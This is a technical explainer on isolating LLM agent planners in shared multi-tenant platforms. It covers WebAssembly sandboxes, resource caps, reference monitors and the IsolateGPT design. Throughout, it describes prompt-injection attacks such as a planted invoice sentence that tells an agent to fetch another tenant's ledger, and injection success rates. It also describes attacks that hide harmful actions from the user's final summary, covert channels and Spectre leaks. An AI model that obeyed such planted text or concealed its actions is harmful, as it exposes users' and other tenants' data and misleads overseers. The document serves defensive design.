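# Isolation, resource limits and mediated interfaces for LLM planners in shared agent platforms

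## What a planner is and why a platform treats it as untrusted

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text in response to text, chooses the actions to complete a task. An agent platform is a service that runs such agents for several users or organisations on shared machines and software. Each of these customers is called a tenant, and its data and components must stay inaccessible to the other tenants. The planner is the part of an agent that chooses the next steps. It consists of the model's output and the loop of ordinary code that turns this output into requests.

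A planner can choose wrongly, and outsiders can manipulate it through the documents it reads. Three measures protect other tenants from such a planner. An isolation boundary separates its memory, files and network from everything else. Resource caps limit memory, processor time, processes, model calls or spending, and the program inside the boundary cannot raise them. A mediated interface is the only path to the outside, and trusted software checks every request made through it. A sandbox combines an isolation boundary, resource caps and a policy on what may cross the boundary.

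Suppose two accounting firms, North and South, are tenants of the same platform. Each keeps its ledger there and has an agent that books incoming invoices.

### One request, from message to result

An accountant at North asks the agent to book this week's invoices. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an invoice agent that works step by step would follow the same order:

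1. The loop assembles the context, which is the text the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, the earlier conversation and the accountant's message.
2. The loop sends the context to an inference server, a machine that runs the model, and receives text back.
3. That text is either a closing message to the user or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool plus arguments, such as "read file" and the path of an invoice. Nothing has happened to any file yet. The call is a proposal in a few words of structured text.
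4. The agent's software executes the call.
5. The loop appends the result, here the text of the invoice, to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then for a single user message.

The model, the loop and the tools often run in different places, and a sandbox rarely holds all of them. The loop usually reaches the model over a network, often on a server shared by many tenants. The platform can still enclose the loop. In Codex, the loop also keeps the conversation history and sends all of it with each request, so that the server can treat every call as new.

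The sandbox that Codex describes to its model covers only the shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, run outside this sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. An agent's loop can therefore run in a sandbox while some of its tools do not.

### Failure without an attacker

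A planner can go wrong without being attacked. A model usually samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same context can produce different tool calls, and some of them will be mistakes. Testing does not rule out such mistakes. OpenAI concedes in a September 9 note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the safety tests of its flagship model, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

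One of the simplest planner errors is repeating a failed action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this error in agents that decide one step at a time. A tool call fails, the error goes into the context, and the model proposes the same call again. In variant 2 of the North and South example, North's planner tries to open a damaged invoice file, gets an error and keeps trying, using memory and model calls that South's agent also needs.

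The total number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) sent to the model grows faster than the number of rounds, because every call carries the whole conversation so far. If the first context has *p* tokens and each round adds *c*, then *n* rounds send *np* + *cn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. In an invented example with 5,000 tokens at the start, 1,000 more per round and 200 rounds, the total is 20.9 million tokens, compared with 1 million if the context never grew. Bolin confirms the quadratic growth for the data Codex sends, although caching the repeated part keeps the model's computation closer to linear. The context window, the most text a model can take in one call, does not reliably stop the loop, because Codex automatically replaces a conversation that gets too long with a shorter version and continues.

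### Instructions inside an invoice

In variant 1, an outsider supplies the instruction. A supplier sends North an invoice containing a sentence, perhaps in white type, that asks the reader to fetch South's ledger and attach it to the reply. North's planner opens the invoice because the task requires it, and the sentence enters the context along with the amounts and dates. If the model follows the sentence, this is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material an agent reads as if it were an instruction. Fortune (2025) quoted George Chalhoub of University College London as saying that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

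Codex labels the items in its context with roles, which rank the system's text above the user's. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give an item, and no program blocks an action because the idea for it came from a document such as an invoice.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes to measure how often indirect prompt injection works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action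 and gave no sign of it in its final answer, so an accountant at North would have read an ordinary summary.

The participants had an easier job than a real supplier would, because they could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. However, they had only one turn, so they could not adapt a second message to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as an estimate of how often attacks occur in practice.

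Newer models resist prompt injection better, some of them much better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic also reported no successful attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, which led to the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent samples, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3% per scenario (at 95% confidence). According to the same article, OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

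OpenAI's own tests suggest that prompt injection succeeds more often through documents than through the chat window. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% when an automated attacker wrote directly into the chat and 3.77% when the instructions were hidden in content that an agent processed.

A 0.2% risk may be tolerable for a single firm, but a platform operator has to multiply it by the number of documents that all tenants' agents open. A supplier can also send more invoices at almost no cost. If the test rate carried over to real use, a thousand planted invoices would produce about two successful attacks.

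Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an agent fix its complete plan before it reads any outside material. Planted text then cannot add a step, such as a visit to South's ledger, but it can still corrupt the data that passes through the planned steps. In their example, an attacker hides a payload in a company report, and the agent summarises the report and emails it to the chief executive as planned. An invoice agent also has to react to what the invoices contain, which limits how much of its plan it can fix in advance.

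### Proposals and enforcement

If no model or planning method gives certainty, the remaining option is to assume that the planner will sometimes be wrong and to limit the consequences. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) bases its architecture on this assumption. It proposes a control layer for agents, above the ordinary operating system, that separates reasoning, policy and execution. Reasoning is untrusted, and its outputs are "proposals rather than commands". Policy software authorises or refuses each proposal, refusing by default when the case is unclear, and execution software carries out the authorised ones.

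Under this scheme, the model's reasoning can be unpredictable as long as enforcement is deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same policy and conditions must always get the same answer. In variant 1, the model may well propose to fetch South's ledger, but a program compares the proposal with North's permissions and refuses it, however persuasive the invoice was.

A platform kernel is the trusted software that authorises and carries out the actions a planner proposes. It is different from the OS kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, processes and devices. A platform kernel is usually an ordinary program running on top of an OS kernel, so an attacker who takes over the OS kernel can read the platform kernel's memory and skip its checks.

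Both kernels therefore belong to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must all work correctly for the protection to hold. For their own layer, Sharma and Shah include the policy engine, the mediation layer, the sandbox controls and the audit log in this base, and exclude the language model, summarisers and classifiers. However, they grant that some policies may rely on a classifier's opinion, for example on whether a document is confidential, so deterministic enforcement can depend on a non-deterministic judgement.

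Sharma and Shah make a design argument without measurements, so their paper cannot show how much overhead such a layer adds or how well it works. They also acknowledge that checking actions one at a time can miss a series of permitted actions that together cause harm.

Isolation between tenants protects South from North's planner but does much less to protect North from it. The competition's organisers designed the harmful actions to be close to the agent's current task, such as marking an urgent email as read while sorting the inbox. If North's planner followed a planted instruction to book the supplier's invoice twice in North's own ledger, every tenancy check would pass.

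### Five routes from North to South

The threat model assumes that North's planner may issue any request, whether because of an error, an injection or a hostile person at North. It also assumes that the platform's operator, hardware and trusted software work as intended. Some designers assume less. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) treats model providers, tool providers and the cloud operator as separate parties, and requires that an agent's data stay confidential even if the cloud operator is malicious.

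Under the simpler model, five routes lead from one tenant to the other:

| Route | How it could open | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory and files | Both firms' loops run in one process or write to one temporary folder | An isolation boundary around each loop |
| Network | North's loop connects directly to South's database | An isolation boundary with no way out except the mediated interface |
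| Credentials | North's loop holds a key that also opens South's records | A mediated interface that keeps keys outside the sandbox |
| Shared services | A ledger or search service that both firms use returns South's data to North | A mediated interface that ties every request to North |
| Exhaustion of shared resources | North's loop uses up memory, processor time or model calls that South needs | Resource caps |

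Standard isolation boundaries include processes, containers, virtual machines and microVMs. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the OS kernel assigns. A container is a group of processes that the kernel also gives a private view of the machine's files, network and other processes. All containers on a machine share one kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose other workloads on the physical machine. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few virtual devices, designed to start quickly.

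None of these separates one text from another inside the planner. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces process isolation back to timesharing computers, where several programs first had to share resources, and finds no deliberate equivalent in the agents it examines. Those agents call tools one after another, and all the results go into the same model context. A boundary around North's loop keeps South's files out of North's context, but that context still holds both the supplier's invoice and North's instructions.

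For the network row, Sharma and Shah insist that operating-system and network controls must force all tool calls through the mediation layer, because a planner with any other connection could bypass it. For credentials, they favour capabilities, which are unforgeable grants that each permit a named action on a named resource within stated bounds, such as reading North's ledger until the end of the day. A manipulated planner can misuse a capability only within those bounds.

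Shared services are the hardest route to close, since the request arrives by a permitted path at a service that North is supposed to use. Many services accept a tenant's name as a parameter and check that the caller may act for that tenant. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with language models as callers. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible pretext, it asked for data outside the task's scope 26 times, and the service delivered the data each time. The service correctly checked whether the caller was entitled to the data, but it left the choice of tenant to the model.

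A shared search index poses a similar problem, because a document can be relevant to a query even when the person asking isn't allowed to read it. *Securing the Agent* (2026) places the permission check on the server, where it applies regardless of what the model has read.

Preventing resource exhaustion requires more than one kind of cap. A loop that waits for an inference server uses hardly any processor time on its own machine, so a stuck planner can register as idle in the operating system while it keeps making model calls. Sharma and Shah therefore want separate accounts for reasoning and execution. In variant 2, a memory cap would stop the growth of the loop's stored history, but only a cap on model calls or spending would stop the calls.

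A leak between tenants can cross several internal boundaries. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) sorts the research by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, and system and environment. It does not list a boundary between tenants. In variant 1, the problem enters with a document from the environment and, if it reaches South, does so through a tool.

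### What the checking software must satisfy

The platform must therefore rely on the software that does the checking. The classic standard for that software comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. An untrusted planner is in much the same position as the "malicious user" Anderson's panel worried about, who has legitimate access to the machine and runs his own programs to seize control of it or reach other people's data.

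The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three criteria:

- Nobody can tamper with it, since a monitor that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It always runs. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same criteria.
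- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these criteria to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf, which violates the second criterion. If the operating system itself is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor has between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to meet the third criterion.

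A language model also fails the third criterion, because nobody can analyse a large model completely. This is a better reason to keep it out of the trusted computing base than any particular injection rate. Attack competitions are no substitute for complete analysis. Anderson already argued that teams of hired intruders can reveal flaws, but that when they find none, the system's security is unknown.

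The criteria also assume conditions that the monitor cannot provide. Anderson lists reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. If the platform mistakes an employee of North for one of South at login, even a flawless monitor will let that employee open South's ledger.

### The confinement problem

A year later Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how a customer who gives data to someone else's service program can stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, named this the confinement problem, and it underlies sandboxes for untrusted programs. He thought people already knew how to prevent unauthorised access well enough, so he focused on leakage.

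Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can store the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file or send a message. Other leaks use things that nobody meant for communication. The service can encode a few bits in the bill it issues. If the system forbids reading and writing a file at the same time, the service can also use file locks. One program opens the file to signal a 1, and another detects the signal when it fails to open the same file. With two more files to signal "ready" and "received", the service can send a continuous stream of bits. It can also vary its load on the machine while a second program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels.

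A confined program that calls no other program cannot leak information, but forbidding all calls is impractical because even a request to the operating system counts as one. Lampson's workable version lets a confined program call trusted programs and requires any other program it calls to be confined too. An agent can easily break this rule. In Codex, for example, MCP tools run outside the sandbox, so each one has to be trustworthy.

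Lampson wanted the customer to determine in advance what the service may put into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, for example by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk accesses. He admitted that this might be very inefficient. A more efficient alternative was to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate.

Suppose planted text has manipulated both North's and South's planners on a shared agent platform. Even if the planners share no file, connection or data service, South's could still signal to North's by varying the load it places on a processor or inference server that both use. Resource caps narrow this channel by limiting how much either planner can change the load, but the load can still vary below the cap.

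## A planner loop inside a WebAssembly module

WebAssembly provides an isolation boundary, resource caps and a mediated interface in one small design. Compilers translate languages such as C, C++ and Rust into WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format. Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google developed it for browsers and released it in 2017 (Harnes and Morrison, *SoK*, 2024). Cloud services have since adopted it to run customers' code.

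A WebAssembly module is a file of WebAssembly code. Outside the browser, a program called the host loads the module through a runtime, which turns the module's instructions into machine code and enforces the format's rules. On an agent platform, the host would be the platform's own software and each tenant's planner loop would be a module, while the model stays on its inference server.

### Linear memory

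A module can read and write only its linear memory, a contiguous array of bytes. Pointers in the original program become offsets into this array, so North's module cannot express the address of a byte that belongs to South. Wasmtime, an open-source runtime, normally leaves the addresses around the array inaccessible. According to the *Security* page of its documentation, an access outside the array then causes a processor fault, and the runtime stops the module.

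Harnes and Morrison point out that a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of a data field, can still overwrite other data in the module's array. A malformed invoice could corrupt North's loop this way, but the damage would stay within North's memory.

Linear memory grows in pages of 64 KiB. The module requests more pages with an instruction that returns −1 if the host refuses. The host sets the upper limit when it creates the module's memory, and no instruction inside the module can raise it.

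The host must set this limit explicitly, because Wasmtime sets none by default. The limit applies to each linear memory separately (Wasmtime, *StoreLimitsBuilder*), and the default maximum is 10,000 memories (Wasmtime, *Trait ResourceLimiter*). A host that capped each memory at 64 MiB but kept the default number of memories would in theory permit 625 GiB.

A memory limit also does not reserve memory. If a thousand planners may each use 64 MiB, the machine needs 62.5 GiB to supply them all. If it has less, South's planner can fail to get memory even when it is under its own limit. A host can avoid this by allocating the maximum before the module starts, an option that Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* describes.

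### Host functions

A module starts with no access to files, the network, a clock or other programs. It has no instruction for a system call, the usual way for a program to request something from the OS kernel. It can only calculate and call functions that the host provides, known as host functions. The module must list every host function it needs as an import before it runs.

The list of imports is therefore a complete list of the ways out. A host can grant a great deal through it. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of host functions for files, network connections and clocks, and a module that receives all of them is not very confined. For North's planner, two functions are enough, one to call the model and one to propose an action:

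```
# Host: before North's planner starts
module = load("invoice_planner.wasm")
require imports(module) == {call_model, propose_action}
store = new_store(max_memories = 1, max_pages = 1024)   # 64 MiB
store.fuel = 50_000_000

function call_model(context):
    return inference_server.send(context, key = NORTH_KEY)

function propose_action(request):
    return platform_kernel.decide(tenant = "North", request)

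start(module, store, task)

# Module: the planner loop
context = task
repeat:
    reply = call_model(context)
    if reply is a closing message: return reply
    context = context + reply + propose_action(reply)
```

The store is the runtime's container for a running module and its limits. Fuel limits how many instructions the module can execute. The host functions hold the key for the inference server and the tenant's name outside the module's memory, so the loop cannot reveal the key or change the tenant's name from "North" to "South".

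In variant 1, the loop first proposes to read the supplier's invoice. The host copies the text into North's linear memory, and the loop sends it to the model with the rest of the context. The model follows the planted sentence and returns a request for South's ledger. The loop passes this request to `propose_action`. The host adds North's name to it, and the platform kernel refuses the request.

WebAssembly only forced the request to go through `propose_action`; it did not detect anything suspicious. If the host had offered a function that fetches any web address, the same planted sentence could have made the planner send North's own ledger to the supplier without going through the platform kernel.

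In variant 2, the loop keeps proposing to open the damaged file. If each round adds 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, the 64 MiB memory cap alone would stop the planner only after more than 16,000 rounds. If each round takes 100,000 instructions, the fuel runs out after 500 rounds, which is still 83 minutes of pointless work at ten seconds per model call. South keeps its memory and most of the processor time, but North has paid for 500 model calls.

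### How the runtime counts fuel

The runtime adds instructions that count fuel to the machine code it generates. Alex Crichton, a Wasmtime developer, explained the method in Parsons's forum thread *Fuel and async execution* (2022). Nearly every WebAssembly instruction uses one unit of fuel, and the code checks how much remains at the start of each loop and function. When the fuel runs out, the host can end the program or pause it and decide later whether to continue.

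Fuel is deterministic, so a module given the same input and fuel always stops at the same place, which makes failures easy to reproduce. But the unit of fuel depends on the runtime. Wasmi, another runtime, also deducts fuel based on the number of bytes copied, so a fuel limit that suits one runtime may be wrong for the other.

Wasmtime offers a faster alternative in which the host advances a global counter, the epoch, at regular intervals, and the module stops once the counter reaches a deadline. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* reports a slowdown of around 10% from epochs. According to Wasmtime's *Struct Config*, programs in some measurements ran up to two or three times slower with fuel than with epochs. A planner loop spends most of its time waiting for the model, so the difference would hardly affect its total running time. Because epochs depend on elapsed time, repeated runs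 of the same program may be interrupted at different places.

### What fuel misses

Neither mechanism limits time spent inside a host function. A call to `call_model` uses one unit of fuel unless the host deducts more, however long the answer takes. If the inference server never answers, the planner waits forever without using more fuel, and it may occupy a thread that South's planner needs. The usual remedy is to write the host function so that the runtime can suspend the module during the call, and to put a timeout on the whole run. A timeout does not limit how many quick calls the planner makes, so the host also needs a budget for model calls.

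Restarts can also let a planner use more fuel than intended. A new store in Wasmtime has no fuel, so the host has to add some before the module can run. If the host adds 50 million units after every crash, a planner that crashes and restarts a hundred times can use 5 billion. Starting a module can also take work that fuel does not measure. In Wasmtime's own tests, an empty module uses 0 units and a module that runs one empty function uses 1, however long the runtime takes to load them. The host should therefore carry the remaining fuel over from one start to the next and limit the number of starts.

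The module's memory cap also doesn't cover the host's memory. Each time `call_model` runs, the host may copy the whole context into a buffer, and `ResourceLimiter` does not count that copy. A size limit on every argument bounds these copies, and an operating-system cap on the host process can bound memory use that the size limit misses.

Running out of stack space in a host function can end South's work immediately. Host functions use the stack of the thread that called them. Wasmtime limits the stack space of WebAssembly code to 512 KiB by default, but if a host function uses up the thread's stack, the operating system usually aborts the entire process, which stops every planner in it.

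### Certified purity

The import check is a single line in the pseudocode. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, McCann (2026) builds a whole architecture around it for Mashin, a company whose platform runs AI workflows. Small programs called executors carry out the steps of a workflow. Like the planner in Sharma and Shah's scheme, an executor only proposes actions. Its proposals, called directives, are records such as "call this model with this text".

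This arrangement works only if executors cannot act on their own. An earlier version of Mashin ran them on BEAM, the Erlang and Elixir virtual machine, and checked which modules each executor imported. McCann lists five ways around that check. For example, an executor could build the name of a networking function from pieces of text at runtime and then call it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do something like this. An analyser could reject every program it cannot prove safe, but on BEAM that would rule out most ordinary programs.

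WebAssembly replaces this analysis with a list comparison. McCann defines a whitelist of host functions that only transform data or record a directive. A certifier reads the module's imports, classifies them and signs a certificate with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the module and another of the classification. Before an executor runs, a gate

1. verifies the signature,
2. compares both hashes,
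3. reads the imports from the module again,
4. checks every import against the current whitelist.

The certificate guarantees that this exact module declares no import outside the whitelist. If the runtime and the host functions work correctly, the module can perform input or output only by returning directives. The guarantee holds for any code inside the module, including code that nobody has read. It does not cover whether the directives are sensible or permitted.

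The gate as described reads a module's imports itself, so it would still refuse a forbidden import from a thief with the certifier's key, contrary to McCann's warning that such a thief could circumvent the gate entirely. On a single platform, the import check therefore provides most of the protection. The signature matters more to an auditor or a partner company that wants evidence of what ran elsewhere.

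North's planner would fail this check, since `call_model` sends a request over the network while the module waits. To pass, the loop would have to return a directive to call the model and then end. The host would make the call and restart the module with the reply. The module would no longer wait, but it would have to restart after every model call. A fuel limit would then cover only one round, and only the host could count the rounds of a planner stuck on a damaged invoice.

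#### Why host functions stay trusted

The certificate covers the names of the imports, not the code that implements them. One of McCann's executors imports a function named `log`, which the whitelist classifies as pure. If the platform implemented `log` so that it sent each line to an outside server, the executor could use it to send data out, and the certificate would still be valid.

McCann therefore keeps the host functions in the trusted computing base, along with the runtime, the whitelist, the gate and the software that carries out directives. For now, code review is the only check on the host functions. McCann proposes moving them into a separate process with no file or network access, which would protect against such a mistake, but leaves this for future work.

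In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use WebAssembly modules to check evidence that a remote machine runs the expected software in protected hardware. A faulty module cannot take over the host, but it can still give a wrong verdict, so they count an authorised module as trusted to give a correct result. Similarly, the sandbox cannot ensure that North's planner books the right amount.

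#### Why availability needs separate caps

An endless loop performs no input or output, so it is pure. McCann says an executor can exhaust processor time or memory without violating the guarantee, and leaves prevention to fuel, memory caps and timeouts. These have to be switched on, and in version 0.14 of Wasmex, the library McCann used to run the modules, fuel and the memory limit are both off by default.

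The guarantee does not cover confidentiality either. An executor can put a secret in the URL of a proposed request and still be pure, so the software that checks directives has to catch such leaks.

The measured overhead is small. On an Apple computer, the gate took a median of 49 to 53 microseconds for the larger executors (the abstract gives 39 to 42). Running an executor once took 256 to 398 microseconds, compared with about 800 milliseconds for a typical model call. Without a cache of compiled modules, a run took about 5.5 milliseconds. McCann measured four ordinary executors and did not report any attempt to break out. The proofs are on paper and have not been machine-checked.

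### Planners that fit badly

A WebAssembly module cannot start another process, so a planner that works through a shell cannot run that shell inside the module. Python can run through Pyodide, a WebAssembly version of the Python interpreter, but packages with code in C or another compiled language need that code built for WebAssembly. McCann knows of no compiler from Elixir to WebAssembly.

A full browser would also have to run outside the module, because it normally consists of several processes with network access. The planner can still propose a shell command or a click through `propose_action`, but the program that carries it out needs its own sandbox, since the module isolates only the planner loop. This design suits an invoice agent that exchanges text with a model and a ledger service much better than it suits a coding agent.

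### Flaws in the runtime

All the modules in a process depend on the same runtime. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) lists a series of flaws that people found with the help of language models. Two were critical and could let a module access memory outside its sandbox.

One of these concerned the translation of memory accesses for ARM processors. It affected only modules with 64-bit memories, and only if the host had switched off a protection that is on by default, according to *Wasmtime*, an advisory on the Julia programming language's security site. North's 64 MiB planner does not need a 64-bit memory, and a host can disable 64-bit memories. But limits on imports or fuel would not protect against a runtime that computes the wrong address.

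### Leaks through the processor

Modules in one process can leak data even when the runtime has no flaw. A modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it touched can remain in its cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can measure which data loads quickly and infer what the processor read. Spectre attacks use this to get past checks that would stop the program in normal execution.

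*Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated three forms of the attack on WebAssembly. A malicious module could read beyond its own memory, or trick either another module or the host into revealing secrets. Swivel's modified compiler restricted what the processor could reach while guessing. Versions that made attacks harder slowed standard benchmarks by at most 10.3%, and versions that eliminated all three forms slowed them by 3.3% to 240.2%.

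Five years later, the problem is still open. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' web code, places thousands of tenants in one process and separates them with V8, the JavaScript and WebAssembly engine in Google's Chrome browser. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, including Cloudflare engineers, read a login token from a test victim in the live service at up to 12 bits per second (*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, 2026). At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds. An earlier attack read 120 bits per hour. They ran the new attack at night on a lightly loaded machine, and its success rate fell as the load rose.

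Cloudflare had frozen the clock during execution to prevent such measurements, so the attackers fetched the time from a server over the network. The lack of a clock import in North's module is therefore only a partial defence. If the platform kernel let North contact a server of its choice, North could use that server's replies as a clock.

Cloudflare has since removed many of the raw memory addresses that the attack relied on, improved its detection and added memory-protection keys, a processor feature that blocks access to marked areas of memory. Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that removing these addresses stops their attack, but they expect that attackers could build others. They tested V8, so their leak rate does not apply to Wasmtime. Wasmtime's documentation lists only a few basic Spectre protections and describes the subject as ongoing research.

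All these attacks require the attacker to choose the code that runs in the module. If the platform wrote the planner loop, a planted sentence in an invoice can change the text the loop handles but not the loop's code. This protection is lost if tenants upload their own loops, or if the loop runs code that the model wrote. In those cases, the platform could give each tenant a separate process, as browsers do for different websites. Disselkoen and colleagues caution that separate processes stop a module from reading a neighbour's memory directly, but that the module can still make the processor leak the neighbour's secrets.

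## IsolateGPT and ACE: dividing the planner into isolated parts

A WebAssembly module keeps North's planner out of South's memory, but everything North's planner reads still enters one context. Two research prototypes divide the planner itself, so that text from an outside source reaches only some of its parts. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives every application its own model and memory. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues) finalizes the whole plan before any outside text arrives. Both papers appeared at NDSS, a security conference, IsolateGPT in 2025 and ACE in 2026.

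IsolateGPT and ACE are designs for assistants that use third-party applications, such as an email service or a cloud drive. An application consists of a description of what it does, written in ordinary language for the model, and usually an interface for requests. A conventional assistant puts the descriptions and results of all applications into one context, so each application can influence how the model uses the others.

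This can cause problems even without an attacker. In one of Wu and colleagues' case studies, a fiction-writing application instructed the model to treat every request as a story prompt, while a medical application instructed it to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and pain, the model mixed a diagnosis with a story about a mysterious being called Fatigue. In another, a flight-booking application requested any personal information already on record, and the model sent it the user's history of heart surgery.

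### Hub, spokes and operators

IsolateGPT runs each application in its own spoke, along with a model, a memory of the user's interactions with that application, and an operator. A central hub receives the user's requests and has its own model for planning, a memory that covers all applications, and another operator.

An operator is ordinary code that follows fixed steps and contains no model. Only operators exchange messages between the parts, so planted text cannot change how they route and check messages. The text can still travel inside a message and influence the model that receives it.

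For this reason, the protocol between spokes restricts what a message may contain. Spokes cannot contact each other directly. Each receives a list of functions that applications could provide, such as retrieving a file, but the list does not reveal which applications the user has installed. When a spoke requests a function, the hub returns the formats for the request and the answer, and a temporary identifier in place of the other application's name. The operators drop any message that does not fit the format.

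Software can check a date or a whole number this way, but it cannot reliably tell whether free text contains a malicious instruction. IsolateGPT therefore shows messages containing free text to the user for approval.

### An email with an attachment

In Wu and colleagues' main example, the user wants to email John Doe a report that is stored in a cloud drive.

1. The hub's operator passes the request to the hub's planner, which reads the descriptions of the available applications. It chooses email as the main application and the cloud drive as a helper.
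2. With the user's permission, the operator starts the email spoke and gives it the request and any stored data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model makes its own plan, which requires a file. The spoke's operator asks the hub for a function that retrieves files.
4. The hub compares this with its own plan. The cloud drive is part of that plan, so the permission dialog carries no warning. Once the user agrees, the hub returns the message formats.
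5. The email spoke's operator sends a request in the right format, and the hub passes it to the cloud drive spoke after the user has approved it.
6. The cloud drive spoke's operator checks the format, and its model uses the application to fetch the file. The answer returns through the hub, again with the user's approval.
7. The email spoke prepares the message. Sending it is irreversible, so the user has to confirm.

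If the user has granted no permissions in advance, one email therefore takes at least five confirmations. The user can reduce this number by allowing an exchange for a whole session or permanently. IsolateGPT does not accept permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

### Process isolation and limits

The hub and each spoke run as separate processes. Linux's seccomp facility restricts the system calls each process can make. The permitted calls include exiting, reading, and writing to the files and connections the process needs. Another facility, setrlimit, caps processor time, virtual memory and the size of the files a process creates. The paper's appendix names these limits but gives no values. An application can send network requests only to its own root domain, meaning the servers under one registered web address.

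None of the three caps counts model calls, which a stuck planner like the one in variant 2 would keep making.

### Attacks that reached the user

For comparison, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, an assistant with the same features but a single shared context. They ran both systems on GPT-4 and tested them with 1,598 attack cases. Of these, 1,054 came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. The other 544 were attempts to steal data from the assistant's own memory.

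Attacks on VanillaGPT succeeded in 20.2% of cases, and most of the rest failed because GPT-4 recognised them. For IsolateGPT, the evaluation counted how often an attack got as far as a permission dialog. This happened in 7.6% of cases, or about 121 attacks, and every one of those dialogs carried a warning that the request was unexpected. In their conference talk, Wu and colleagues (2025) grouped the results by type of attack:

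| Attack | Cases | Succeeded against VanillaGPT | Reached a dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application manipulates another | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| One application steals another's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| An application steals data from the assistant's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |

IsolateGPT's true success rate lies between zero and the figure in the last column, depending on how users respond to warnings. Wu and colleagues assume that users refuse every request that carries a warning. They do not report how often warnings appear during harmless tasks, and users who see many false alarms may start to ignore them. The low figures for the assistant's memory are weak evidence of protection, because Wu and colleagues attribute them to the benchmark's prompts, which asked for data under different names from those the memory used.

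One case study resembles variant 1. An attacker planted an email instructing the model to take a sensitive document from the user's cloud drive, send it to the attacker and delete both emails. VanillaGPT carried out every instruction. In IsolateGPT, the request to the cloud drive required the user's consent, and the attack failed.

IsolateGPT is not designed to prevent harm within a single application. The same email could still manipulate the email spoke's model, which has access to the rest of the mailbox.

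### Why more applications mean more overhead

Wu and colleagues used 103 queries from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, to test whether isolation breaks anything. Both systems answered every query correctly when applications worked alone or side by side. When applications had to exchange data, both gave the right final answer 95% of the time.

IsolateGPT's overhead was under 30% for 75.73% of the queries, which is 78 of the 103. However, 62 of the 103 queries used one application or none, and the averages for the others look much worse:

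| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One application | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several applications, no exchange | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several applications, exchanging data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

When several applications worked side by side, the extra time rose from about 6 seconds with fewer than three applications to about 69 seconds with ten or more, but each group contained only two queries.

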